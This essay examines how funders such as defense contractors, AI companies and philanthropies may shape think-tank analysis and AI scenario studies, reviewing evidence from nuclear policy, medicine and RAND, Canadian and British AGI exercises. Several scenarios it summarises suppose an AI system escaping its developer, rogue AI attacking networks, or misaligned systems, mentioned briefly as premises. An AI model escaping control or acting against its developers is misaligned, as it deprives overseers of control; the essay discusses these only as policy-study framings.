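A scenario in which China wins a war because the Pentagon fielded AI too slowly would support faster procurement, which would benefit Palantir and Anduril most. Each had only about $900 million in defense revenue in fiscal 2025, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, and slow purchasing makes it harder for newer companies to catch up. Lockheed Martin would welcome a bigger budget, but it might lose work to these rivals if procurement rules changed. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had less to gain from military demand then, because the Trump administration had designated it a supply chain risk.

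Cloud companies and Nvidia would benefit if a study recommended more public spending on computing. The national research infrastructure that Schmidt's commission proposed was meant to help researchers who could not afford enough computing power, but much of the money would go to whoever supplied the chips and servers.

Most AI developers would benefit from lighter regulation, and a scenario in which regulation lets China overtake the United States is a good argument for it. Schmidt made this argument in December 2021, proposing that the government wait until "something bad happens" before deciding how to regulate AI. A scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer supports stricter rules. Those rules could still help a large developer if they required expensive safety tests that smaller competitors would struggle to pay for.

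Companies disagree most about export controls. American limits on selling advanced chips to China had cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales before President Trump relaxed them in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia would therefore gain from a study concluding that the controls don't work. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would also leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. It spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls among its main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI focuses more on copyright, energy and infrastructure, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer argued in *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.

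### Shared interests and influence

CNAS published a paper recommending that the military spend tens of billions of dollars on additional B-21 bombers. The paper did not mention that Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21, is one of CNAS's largest donors, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021). CSIS has praised Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, while taking at least $250,000 from each of five companies eligible to work on it.

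The B-21 paper should have disclosed the donation. But the donation doesn't show that Northrop Grumman changed the paper. Its author may have favored bombers for years, or the advice may have been right. A reversal in a think tank's position soon after a gift would be more suspicious.

Comparing funded analysts with unfunded ones can also help. The Heritage Foundation has supported missile defense since the Reagan years, and it still does after deciding in 2023 to refuse money from the defense industry. So an organization can hold CSIS's view without taking the industry's money, although Heritage had accepted some in the past. RAND refuses funds from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon. As worded, this rule would not exclude Amazon or OpenAI, whose main customers are outside the Pentagon.

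A conclusion that hurts a donor is better evidence of independence, and there are two modest examples involving Nvidia. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS argued on Bloomberg television that allegations of chip diversion and Chinese influence involving the company were serious and deserved a thorough investigation. In July 2026 CSET's Sam Bresnick contributed to an article in The Wire China about how Nvidia's Chinese partners had supplied organizations linked to China's military, according to CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026). CSET had little money to lose, since Nvidia's recorded gifts to it are between $2,500 and $14,999. CNAS risked more, since Nvidia had given it at least $100,000 in a single year, but a television interview is a much smaller commitment than a study. A full scenario study that was paid for by a chip or cloud company and advised the government to buy less from that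 company would be stronger evidence.

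## What research has found about funding and policy analysis

A single case, such as a CNAS analyst criticizing a donor on television, can't show how often money changes what analysts write. A few researchers have looked for patterns across many think tanks, but no published study appears to have done this for AI scenarios. The closest work is on nuclear weapons, where governments and arms makers also pay for much of the analysis.

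### Nuclear policy

In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) asked whether think tanks' donors help explain why mainstream experts so rarely question nuclear deterrence. They started with the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks in a 2017 University of Pennsylvania index, a total of 53 organizations because the lists overlapped. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors, and Transparency International, which works mainly on corruption, leaving 45.

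They then searched donor lists and annual reports for stakeholder funding, meaning money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems or from 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. Of the 45 think tanks, 58 percent had taken money from such companies, 91 percent from such governments, and 56 percent from both. Egeland and Pelopidas write that all 45 had at least one kind of donor, but these percentages imply 42. The difference may come from how they counted the nine institutes with formal ties to such governments.

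The shares are less damning than they sound, because some of the sums were small and the 39 governments include every NATO member at the time, so a donation from Denmark or Norway counts. The bigger problem is that almost every think tank in the sample had this funding. Without an unfunded group for comparison, the survey can't show what effect the money has.

In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders. They found some of them through other interviewees and did not claim that the group was representative. The sample was small, and analysts with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The grant managers had less reason to embarrass their employers, but they were surprisingly blunt. One, at a defense contractor, said the company gave money partly in the hope that recipients would hesitate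 to contradict its interests. Another, who had worked for a foreign ministry, described the power to refuse future funding as "the main deterrent we have."

From these interviews, Egeland and Pelopidas identified three ways in which funders influence analysis: censorship, self-censorship and perspective filtering.

Censorship was the rarest form of influence. A former senior researcher at a top think tank said they had resigned because a director cancelled an entire project under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked for a think tank that closed when its biggest donor, a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, suddenly withdrew its funding. The interviewee attributed the withdrawal to the think tank's critical work on deterrence. Both accounts come from one side only. The withdrawn *Global Trends* draft is better documented, although in that case the sponsor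 also owned the text.

Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the analysts admitted to it. One analyst, when asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, answered "all the time." Egeland and Pelopidas point out that even a small donation can determine whether a think tank keeps a staff member.

Perspective filtering occurs when funders choose whose views get heard. The former foreign ministry official said the ministry had promoted cautious, step-by-step thinkers on arms control and tried to avoid the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Analysts who supported the treaty would have had a harder time finding funding, and officials would have heard less from them, even if the people the ministry paid believed everything they wrote.

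Egeland and Pelopidas consider perspective filtering the most important of the three. They argue that funders often have little say over a particular report but largely decide who gets paid to write one. Filtering is also easier than censorship, because a funder that wants to change a conclusion has to follow the work closely and risk a scandal, while choosing between applicants is a routine part of its work.

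This ranking is a judgment, because 13 interviews can't measure how often anything happens. The interviews may even understate filtering, because a researcher whose project was cancelled can describe it, but someone who never got a job in the field is unlikely to be interviewed.

The analysts disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One said a variety of donors gave analysts more freedom, while another said donors' conflicting interests forced analysts to water down their arguments until nothing interesting was left. A third, whose think tank had close ties to its main funder, felt somewhat protected because the funder could not easily withdraw the money. That supports the case for long-term funding agreements like those of the federally funded research centers.

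Egeland and Pelopidas add in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a shorter account of the work, that they do not accuse every funded expert of bias, and that close relations with governments or companies can sometimes improve an analysis. The European Research Council funded their research, and Pelopidas's research program refuses funding from both the nuclear weapons business and antinuclear activists.

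They left the study of funders who want to abolish nuclear weapons to future research. They assumed that money from nuclear stakeholders encourages safe, conventional advice whether or not a think tank also takes money from abolitionists, and they add that abolitionist funding appears to be tiny by comparison. Their results are therefore harder to apply to AI, where philanthropies worried about catastrophe have given tens of millions of dollars to single institutions. Those philanthropies can filter perspectives too, but their goals often differ from those of the Pentagon and the AI companies, so an analyst turned down by one of these funders has a better chance of finding another than a critic of nuclear deterrence did.

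### The debate over arming Ukraine

In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, a 2023 Quincy Institute brief, Ben Freeman looked for signs of influence in what think tanks published. He found donor information for 27 of 33 leading American foreign policy think tanks, and 21 of those 27 had received money from the Pentagon or its contractors. He then read the top think tanks' ten most recent publications on the war in Ukraine before its first anniversary in February 2023.

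Think tanks with a lot of defense money, such as CSIS and the Atlantic Council, often argued for sending more weapons. Those with little or none wrote about other things. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, published mostly on Russian politics, and in its few recommendations it urged Europe to take on more of the burden. Freeman reported a "clear correlation" between funding and recommendations but said he had not tried to show that one caused the other.

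The correlation is less certain than that phrase suggests. Freeman described the articles instead of scoring them by a fixed standard, and at least four of the ones he quoted were published in March or April 2023, after his cutoff. All ten of the highest-ranked think tanks had some defense funding, so he had no unfunded group among them for comparison. He instead compared the heavily funded ones with Carnegie and the Center for American Progress, which his table lists as funded, and with some lower-ranked organizations. One of these, Human Rights Watch, would presumably have documented Russian war crimes regardless of who funded it.

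Freeman also found that think tanks with defense industry funding received 85 percent of think tank mentions in media articles about American arms and the war, seven times as many as those without it. But 21 of the 27 think tanks, or 78 percent, had such funding. If the mentions cover the same 27, the average funded think tank received about twice as many as the average unfunded one. The funded group also included the most prestigious think tanks, which journalists might have called anyway.

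Quincy, which also runs the Think Tank Funding Tracker, campaigns for military restraint, so it would have welcomed this result. Freeman may still be right that defense money encouraged some of the enthusiasm for arms. But the United States had approved about $48.7 billion in military spending in response to the invasion, and many people in Washington supported that spending without funding from contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

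### Why medicine has better evidence

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for decades, and their evidence is much stronger. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, combined the results of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

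Cochrane reports its results as risk ratios, where a ratio of 1 means that industry-sponsored studies favored the sponsor's product as often as other studies did.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favorable to the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favorable to the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

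If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favorable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Poor methods did not explain the difference, because sponsored trials did as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment.

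The last row of the table matters most for policy analysis because it suggests that sponsored researchers sometimes draw conclusions their own data do not support. Readers can check a drug trial's conclusion against its data, but they have little data to check a scenario study against because it consists almost entirely of interpretation.

The comparison works in medicine because most trial reports name their funders and many trials test similar treatments in similar ways. Researchers can sort thousands of trials by sponsor and count how often the drug worked. Nobody can compare two scenarios about AI in 2040 this way, because there is no agreed measure of which one favors its sponsor.

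Even Cochrane's ratios don't prove that sponsors changed results, since companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to do well. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs, tested against the same alternatives, under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had different funding.

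Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer was the sponsor. Most of this difference came from publication bias, as trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug looked good. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors designed their trials differently in ways the data could show, such as dosage or the patients' age. The effect was smaller after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

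Oostrom also confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors for them. Selection and influence therefore both affected the results, and a simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials would have mixed them together. A sponsor could make the published evidence look more favorable without anyone faking data, just by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. A sponsor with the right to block release could do the same with a scenario study.

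Research on whether drugs are worth their price is closer to policy analysis, because analysts must make assumptions about costs and patients over many years. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* reviewed such studies of statins, which are a class of cholesterol drugs. Every study sponsored by a drug company concluded that the statin it evaluated was good value, even when the alternative was a competing statin. Two rival statins can't each be better value than the other for the same patients, so some of these conclusions probably depended on the assumptions. However, companies might also not have commissioned studies when they expected a bad answer.

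### Military and corporate money in AI research

Researchers have measured how much funding AI research receives far more often than they have tested the funding's effects. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, collected 7,187 documents from the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. They found that even calls for basic research pushed applicants toward military uses. The 2024 call for one prestigious fellowship was for "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but applicants had to relate their work to long-term national security needs.

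This is good evidence that a sponsor shapes the questions researchers ask. Widder and colleagues add that researchers also influence the Pentagon, which adjusts its calls for proposals to what they find exciting. They did not examine the research these grants funded, so their work can't show whether military money changed any findings.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2 percent of those with no listed funder. Companies may have made these papers more influential by paying for computing power and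 publicity, or they may have funded the best researchers.

Employment ties are more common than acknowledged grants. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28 percent had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Policy papers have such ties too. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, had 17 authors, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that five of them had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The missing disclosure doesn't show that Meta or any other company affected the article's advice.

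The best recent attempt to connect money with content is a study of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment that connected the authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49 percent of the papers, but a tie was apparent from the paper itself in only 20 percent.

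Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users' behavior, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. There were also nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics.

Perspective filtering would produce that pattern, but so would self-censorship, if authors who took the companies' money had started to avoid awkward topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether industry ties changed scientists' priorities or companies supported scientists whose priorities already suited them. They also compared topics, not findings, so they don't know whether funded authors reached more favorable conclusions about the platforms.

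For some of the journals' academic editors, they could check public records against CVs. The public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those editors. If think tanks' donor lists are anywhere near as incomplete, some of the organizations that studies like Freeman's count as unfunded may have received funding.

Companies can also offer researchers more than money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data scientists need to study their products. A researcher who turns down a company's money may still need its cooperation, much as an analyst of future wars may need the Pentagon's classified planning scenarios.

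### How to tell selection from influence

Most of this research has the same weakness, which an invented example can show. Suppose 20 analysts write about whether the Pentagon should buy AI systems faster, and a company that sells such systems funds ten of them. Eight of the ten funded analysts support faster buying, compared with two of the ten unfunded ones. That difference could have come about in two quite different ways.

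| | The company picks allies | The company changes minds |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters before any funding | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Supporters among those the company chooses | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Funded analysts who change their advice | 0 | 6 |
| Funded supporters afterward | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Unfunded supporters afterward | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In both histories, a critic who reads only the final reports will find that funded analysts are four times as likely to support the company's position. The whole difference is a selection effect in one history, where nobody wrote anything dishonest, but in the other, six people changed their advice to suit a sponsor.

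Selection can still do harm. If the unfunded analysts run out of money and leave the field, officials will hear from eight supporters and two skeptics, although the original group was evenly split. Stricter rules about who may comment on drafts would not prevent this, though they would help if the company was changing analysts' minds.

To tell whether funding changes analysts' views or goes to analysts who already hold them, researchers need to know what the analysts thought before the money arrived, or what they would have written for someone else. One approach is to follow an institution as its funders change. The Heritage Foundation was among the top recipients of defense industry money from 2014 to 2018 and decided in 2023 to refuse it. Freeman saw signs of greater independence in Heritage's work, including a January 2023 article in which its president promised to confront "well-connected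 defense contractors." But a change of outlook at Heritage may have produced both the article and the decision to refuse the money, in which case the new views led to the change in funding.

A better test would be a case in which a funder left for reasons unrelated to anyone's findings. Evangelista (2025), in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, describes several cases of funders entering or leaving the study of arms control. In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security, which paid for a new center at Harvard and supported a peace studies program at Cornell. In the early 1990s Ford turned to domestic issues, and private support for university research on security fell sharply. Evangelista calls his account idiosyncratic, and it draws heavily on his own career at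 Cornell. It shows how much a field can depend on a few foundations, but it can't isolate the effect of their money, because Ford left as the Cold War ended, which would have changed what scholars studied anyway.

CSET's main donors recently changed from Open Philanthropy to a group that includes Google.org, which could help researchers test whether funding affects AI policy analysis. A researcher could score CSET's recommendations on regulation and export controls before and after the change, then do the same for a think tank whose donors did not change. If CSET's advice moved toward Google's interests and the other think tank's did not, that would suggest funding had an effect, but it would not prove it, because CSET also got a new interim director in 2025.

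Another approach is to compare the same authors' work under two sponsors, much as Oostrom compared the same drugs. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest studying researchers' work before and after they join a company. This removes differences that existed from the start, which matters because people probably join companies they already agree with. RAND would be a good place to try this with scenarios, if some of its researchers work both for Pentagon offices and on donor-supported projects. But the two sponsors rarely ask the same question, so someone would probably have to commission matching studies, for example by having similar teams write about the same escaped AI, some for a defense office and some for a philanthropy.

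Comparing drafts with final texts would be a more direct test, and suitable drafts must exist in some cases. Freeman cites a New York Times report that a defense contractor funding a Hudson Institute project received regular briefings and could suggest revisions to early drafts. A researcher with access to such drafts could compare the recommendations before and after the funder commented and, as a control, before and after comments from reviewers with no stake in the subject. If the recommendations moved toward the funder's interests much more often after its comments than after the reviewers' comments, selection could not explain the difference.

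This method would miss most self-censorship. It would also miss studies that a sponsor shelved, unless the think tank also handed over its unpublished work. Oostrom could trace most of the sponsors' advantage to publication bias only because the data included unpublished trials.

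## Where a sponsor can shape a scenario study

Only the last part of a sponsor's influence can be seen in drafts, because scenario authors make important decisions before they start writing. They choose a question, decide what counts as AGI and when it arrives, invite experts or players, invent a crisis, and list possible responses. The recommendations depend on these choices, so a sponsor who gets involved early can affect the recommendations without asking anyone to change them.

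### The question

RAND says its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests" and that it tries to understand what sponsors are "eager to learn about." Under a contract, this influence is usually easy to trace because the project description contains the question. If a defense office asks the researchers on the hypothetical $400,000 study how to keep the power on after an AI system escapes, they will write about generators and backup controls and have little reason to ask whether the developer should have built the system.

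Gifts leave less evidence of a sponsor's influence. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* thanks Jason Matheny in its acknowledgments for his support in carrying out the study. Matheny decided how RAND spent its gifts from Open Philanthropy, but readers can't tell from the acknowledgments whether he suggested the topic, approved the money or just encouraged the researchers.

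Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that RAND launched its AGI program in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. That wording treats AGI as an event to respond to, so it leaves little room for asking whether anyone should build it. Mitre and Predd argue that if researchers assumed AGI was impossible, the country would have no ideas ready when it arrived. That is a good reason to study AGI, but a more skeptical sponsor could reasonably have paid for a study of what happens if the AI investment boom collapses before AGI arrives.

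A sponsor's leading question doesn't always determine the answer. RAND's program and Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of papers about the "race" to AGI between the United States and China. This made competition the subject but didn't require the papers to favor it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagreed about whether the greatest danger was the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI. Some argued that traditional arms control would not work and proposed new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

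### The definition of AGI and its date

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, requires only that it match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A system that could do almost any office job but couldn't write a decent novel would count as AGI only under the second definition.

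An AI company seeking investors or government support has a reason to prefer the lower bar, because it could announce success earlier. A defense ministry may care more about particular abilities. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought definitions based on benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted to focus instead on whether systems could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or meaningfully affect military outcomes.

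The date of the scenario matters at least as much. RAND sets its crisis exercises 12 to 18 months ahead, the Canadian and British scenarios describe 2030, and Negele and colleagues consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or possibly earlier. If an AI system escapes next year, the government will have to respond with the staff, laws and power plants it already has. If it escapes in 2040, the government has time to negotiate a treaty or train thousands of engineers. The early date would benefit a company with a security product ready to sell, while the later one would benefit a university hoping to open a new department.

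Authors usually print their definition and date, but rarely say who proposed them. The choice often has an innocent explanation. Smith and colleagues, for example, chose a short horizon for the RAND exercise on uncontrolled AI agents because AI was improving so quickly. Readers can test how much a date matters by changing it and checking which advice still makes sense. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make this easy in *AI National Security Scenarios*, their report on the Canadian workshop. They write that 2030 could just as well be 2027 or 2035, and that only the likelihood of each level of AI would change.

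### The experts and players

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) updates scenarios that the British office created in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The office had identified five major uncertainties about AI and given each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the final five. If a sponsor had invited mostly people who thought AI was easy to control, the same method could have produced a different final five.

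Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people for RAND's study, seeking prominent commentators on geopolitics, technology and AI, especially those who had written about all three. They acknowledge that most of the interviewees were AI experts and that the scenarios may share those experts' blind spots. RAND promised the interviewees confidentiality and said it would destroy its notes after publication. This is normal practice and encourages people to speak freely, but it also means that nobody can later use the notes to check whether a donor's friends were overrepresented.

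In an exercise, the players produce most of the findings. RAND ran its exercise on uncontrolled AI agents four times, with 50 places in total. Current or former officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. To find officials, RAND started with offices that worked on AI, then added agencies with national security duties and people recommended by invitees or by its own AI experts. Officials who thought the subject was overblown were probably less likely to be recommended or to accept.

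A table of participants by type, like the one Smith and colleagues published, helps readers notice a lopsided group. To find out whether a sponsor influenced the invitations, readers would also need the list of people who were considered but not invited.

### The opening crisis

A sponsor can sometimes get the conclusion it wants just by choosing the crisis. RAND wrote a volume of war scenarios for the US Army as a companion to *Smarter Power, Stronger Partners*, and said openly that they were mainly meant to support a "central contention" of the first volume, that adversaries would become better able to challenge American forces abroad. The scenarios are reasonable as illustrations of that contention, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because RAND chose them to fit it.

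Smith and colleagues also explain that they "chose to lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because people often describe it as a very large danger. If China was behind the cyberattack, the players wanted to act quickly to prevent a Chinese move in places like the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A sponsor who wanted support for confronting China could gain more by having the scenario make China the attacker than by editing the final report.

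Scenario writers make a similar choice when they decide which futures to include. For the Canadian workshop, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers, which gave 30 possible scenarios. They picked five, favoring extreme ones because these were more challenging and typically more neglected. They thought human control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was highly unlikely on a short timeline, but they included futures that had it because some companies and policymakers were hoping for such control.

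Publishing the full list of 30 lets critics examine the selection. They can ask, for example, why no selected scenario has AI stalling while remaining hard to control.

### The options on offer

Players in RAND's exercises discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs present to them, and the designers write those options. Players can suggest others, but they have two hours and no preparation. If the options for responding to an escaped AI are a counterattack, a shutdown of data centers and a military alert, few players are likely to design a treaty on training AI. To judge how much the options steer players, outsiders would need to see more than one version of them, because Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

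The British scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against them. This is sensible, but it also spares the government from a scenario in which its current policy fails. One of the Government Office for Science's headline findings is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm "without government intervention." Since none of the scenarios includes British intervention, they can't show how much it would help.

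Pavel and colleagues printed the questions they put to their interviewees, so RAND's eight published scenarios can be compared with a draft, which is rarely possible. The draft included a future called "The Corked Bottle," listed under "Governance Wins," in which the world stops developing AGI because the risks seem too great. In the published version, an AI accident leads to a treaty that sets up international monitoring of data centers, and the United States and China both sign it and then secretly evade it. None of the eight shows a pause that works. The only other scenario in which AGI development halts is "Mushroom Cloud Computing," where China fears falling permanently behind and threatens military action over Taiwan.

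Pavel and colleagues made this change partly in response to the experts they interviewed, who doubted that international governance of AGI was feasible, although some favored a single multilateral body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The interviews explain the change better than sponsor influence does, though a sponsor who opposed a treaty would have welcomed it. Whatever the reason, an official who reads only the eight published scenarios will not see a successful pause among the possibilities.

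### The recommendations

To shape a study at the draft stage, a sponsor has to ask for a change or at least comment, and contracts tend to leave better records of this than gifts do. *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War* (Priebe, Frederick and colleagues, 2023) presents four scenarios of a war between major powers, written under an Air Force contract. RAND discloses the contract number and says that it first shared the work with the Department of the Air Force on August 12, 2020. It issued a draft that September, which formal peer reviewers and the department's experts reviewed. The public version came out in May 2023, more than two and a half years later. Security review or ordinary revision could account for the delay, and nothing public shows that the Air Force changed the findings. But a researcher investigating this would know which draft to request and who had commented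 on it.

The Canadian workshop's roughly 30 participants, including security and intelligence officials and people from the AI industry, were invited to comment on a draft of the report. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a recommendation came from an intelligence agency, a company or a professor.

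Some recommendations follow from the research design. Smith and colleagues set out to learn what players wished the government had ready, and players listed many things to build, including a team that could rapidly analyze AI models and a way to shut down infected robots and other connected machines. The researchers did not ask which programs the government should stop, so the design would tend to produce calls for more capacity regardless of who paid.

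### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND's first published report from its series of AGI crisis exercises shows how several of these choices work together. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a race between China and an American company. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, says his team had by then run nine different scenarios a total of 52 times. Other scenarios in the series open very differently. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

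In the first half of Two Moonshots, players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

The Chinese program's $200 billion would be enormous for government research, but it is only two and a half times the $80 billion that, as Pavel and colleagues note, Microsoft alone expected to spend in a single year. Players might have been less alarmed if their briefing had included this comparison. The 12-month deadline probably added to the pressure too, since it left little time for diplomacy.

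Players had to decide whether to believe two technical claims, one that China could reach AGI in a year and another from a company that wanted public money. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. The designers had written a company's request for help into the crisis, so it is not surprising that players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they identified ways to give AI developers access to sensitive or even classified data, all of which would benefit AI companies.

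The players disagreed most about what to fear. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Predd and colleagues warn that some measures to help American developers could make a crisis with China less stable.

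The players all received the same basic scenario from the same institution, yet some still wanted to race China while others wanted to make a deal with it, so the funding did not force a single conclusion on them. But in their summary, Predd and colleagues don't report how many players took each side, and their main recommendations don't address the dispute. They emphasize understanding AI progress at home and abroad, building government capacity to do so, and creating a framework for working with AI companies. Players on either side and almost any sponsor could accept these recommendations.

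A different opening could have changed the discussion even with the same players. If the American company had asked for help because it was losing control of its system, or if Beijing had proposed joint safety inspections along with its program, players would probably have spent less time on energy regulations and more on how to verify an agreement. RAND's donors include several AI-risk funders, who might have been expected to prefer either of these openings. The race scenario is therefore weak evidence that they chose the crisis, although many people who worry about AI risk also worry about races.

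### Five studies compared

The table compares Two Moonshots with four other studies. The last row is a judgment about who would benefit if governments followed the advice or acted on the findings.

| | RAND's eight futures | Two Moonshots | Uncontrolled AI agents | Canadian workshop | British scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Pavel and colleagues | Predd and colleagues | Smith and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Government Office for Science |
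| Date | 2025 | October 2025 | 2025 | Workshop in March 2025, report in 2026 | June 2026 |
| Payer | Gifts to RAND and its operating income | Gifts to RAND and its operating income | Gifts to RAND, some from AI-risk funders, and its operating income | Hosted by a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding and by the Canadian government | British government |
| Question | How could AGI shift power between countries? | How should Washington respond to rival AGI efforts? | How should Washington respond to an attack by rogue AI? | What should security officials prepare for by 2030? | Which futures should British policy be ready for by 2030? |
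| Main rival | China | China | Rogue AI, with China as an early suspect | Rival AI powers, companies or rogue AI | None; the US and China lead competing blocs |
| Loss of control | Central to one future | A concern for some players | The crisis itself | Central to one scenario | A severe risk in one scenario |
| Pause or treaty | A treaty that both powers evade | Some players favor an understanding with China | Players consider cooperating with China | Both recommended as options | British action excluded; global cooperation varies |
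| Who gains | American AI researchers, allies and safety specialists | AI companies and agencies that assess AI | Cyber defense agencies and AI specialists | Middle powers and treaty specialists | Departments that want to intervene and firms that adopt AI |

The funding entry for Two Moonshots comes from RAND's general statement about its AGI center. The Canadian entry is less certain. The report's opening pages name the workshop's hosts, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, but no funder. Open Philanthropy separately lists a $300,000 grant to CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, which ran the workshop with the Privy Council Office.

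Five studies, three of them from RAND, can illustrate how funding might matter but not prove that it does. The table still makes some explanations seem more plausible than others.

Loss of control appears in all five studies, including the one the British government paid for itself. Its scenarios include a future called "Take-Off" in which misaligned systems, meaning AI that doesn't act as people intend, pose severe risks. The British office also worked with the country's AI Security Institute, whose staff specialize in these risks. Timing explains the shared theme at least as well as AI-risk funders' money does, since all five studies appeared in 2025 or 2026, long after the JASON panel had dismissed such fears.

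Who funded a study doesn't predict its view of treaties well either. Open Philanthropy funded both CIGI's initiative and the RAND center that produced the eight futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to be able to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is evidence that people can control it. Pavel and colleagues describe a treaty that fails, and list investment in American leadership first among their implications for policymakers. National position explains this difference better. Canada has little chance of winning a race to AGI, so it has more to gain from rules that bind the countries that might win.

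A study's intended audience can also shape its findings. Negele and colleagues wrote under RAND's name but for European policymakers, and their main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI. They treat dependence on foreign AI, including American AI, as a major danger. European officials would want to know about that danger, but an American reader could easily mistake the concern for a funder's bias.

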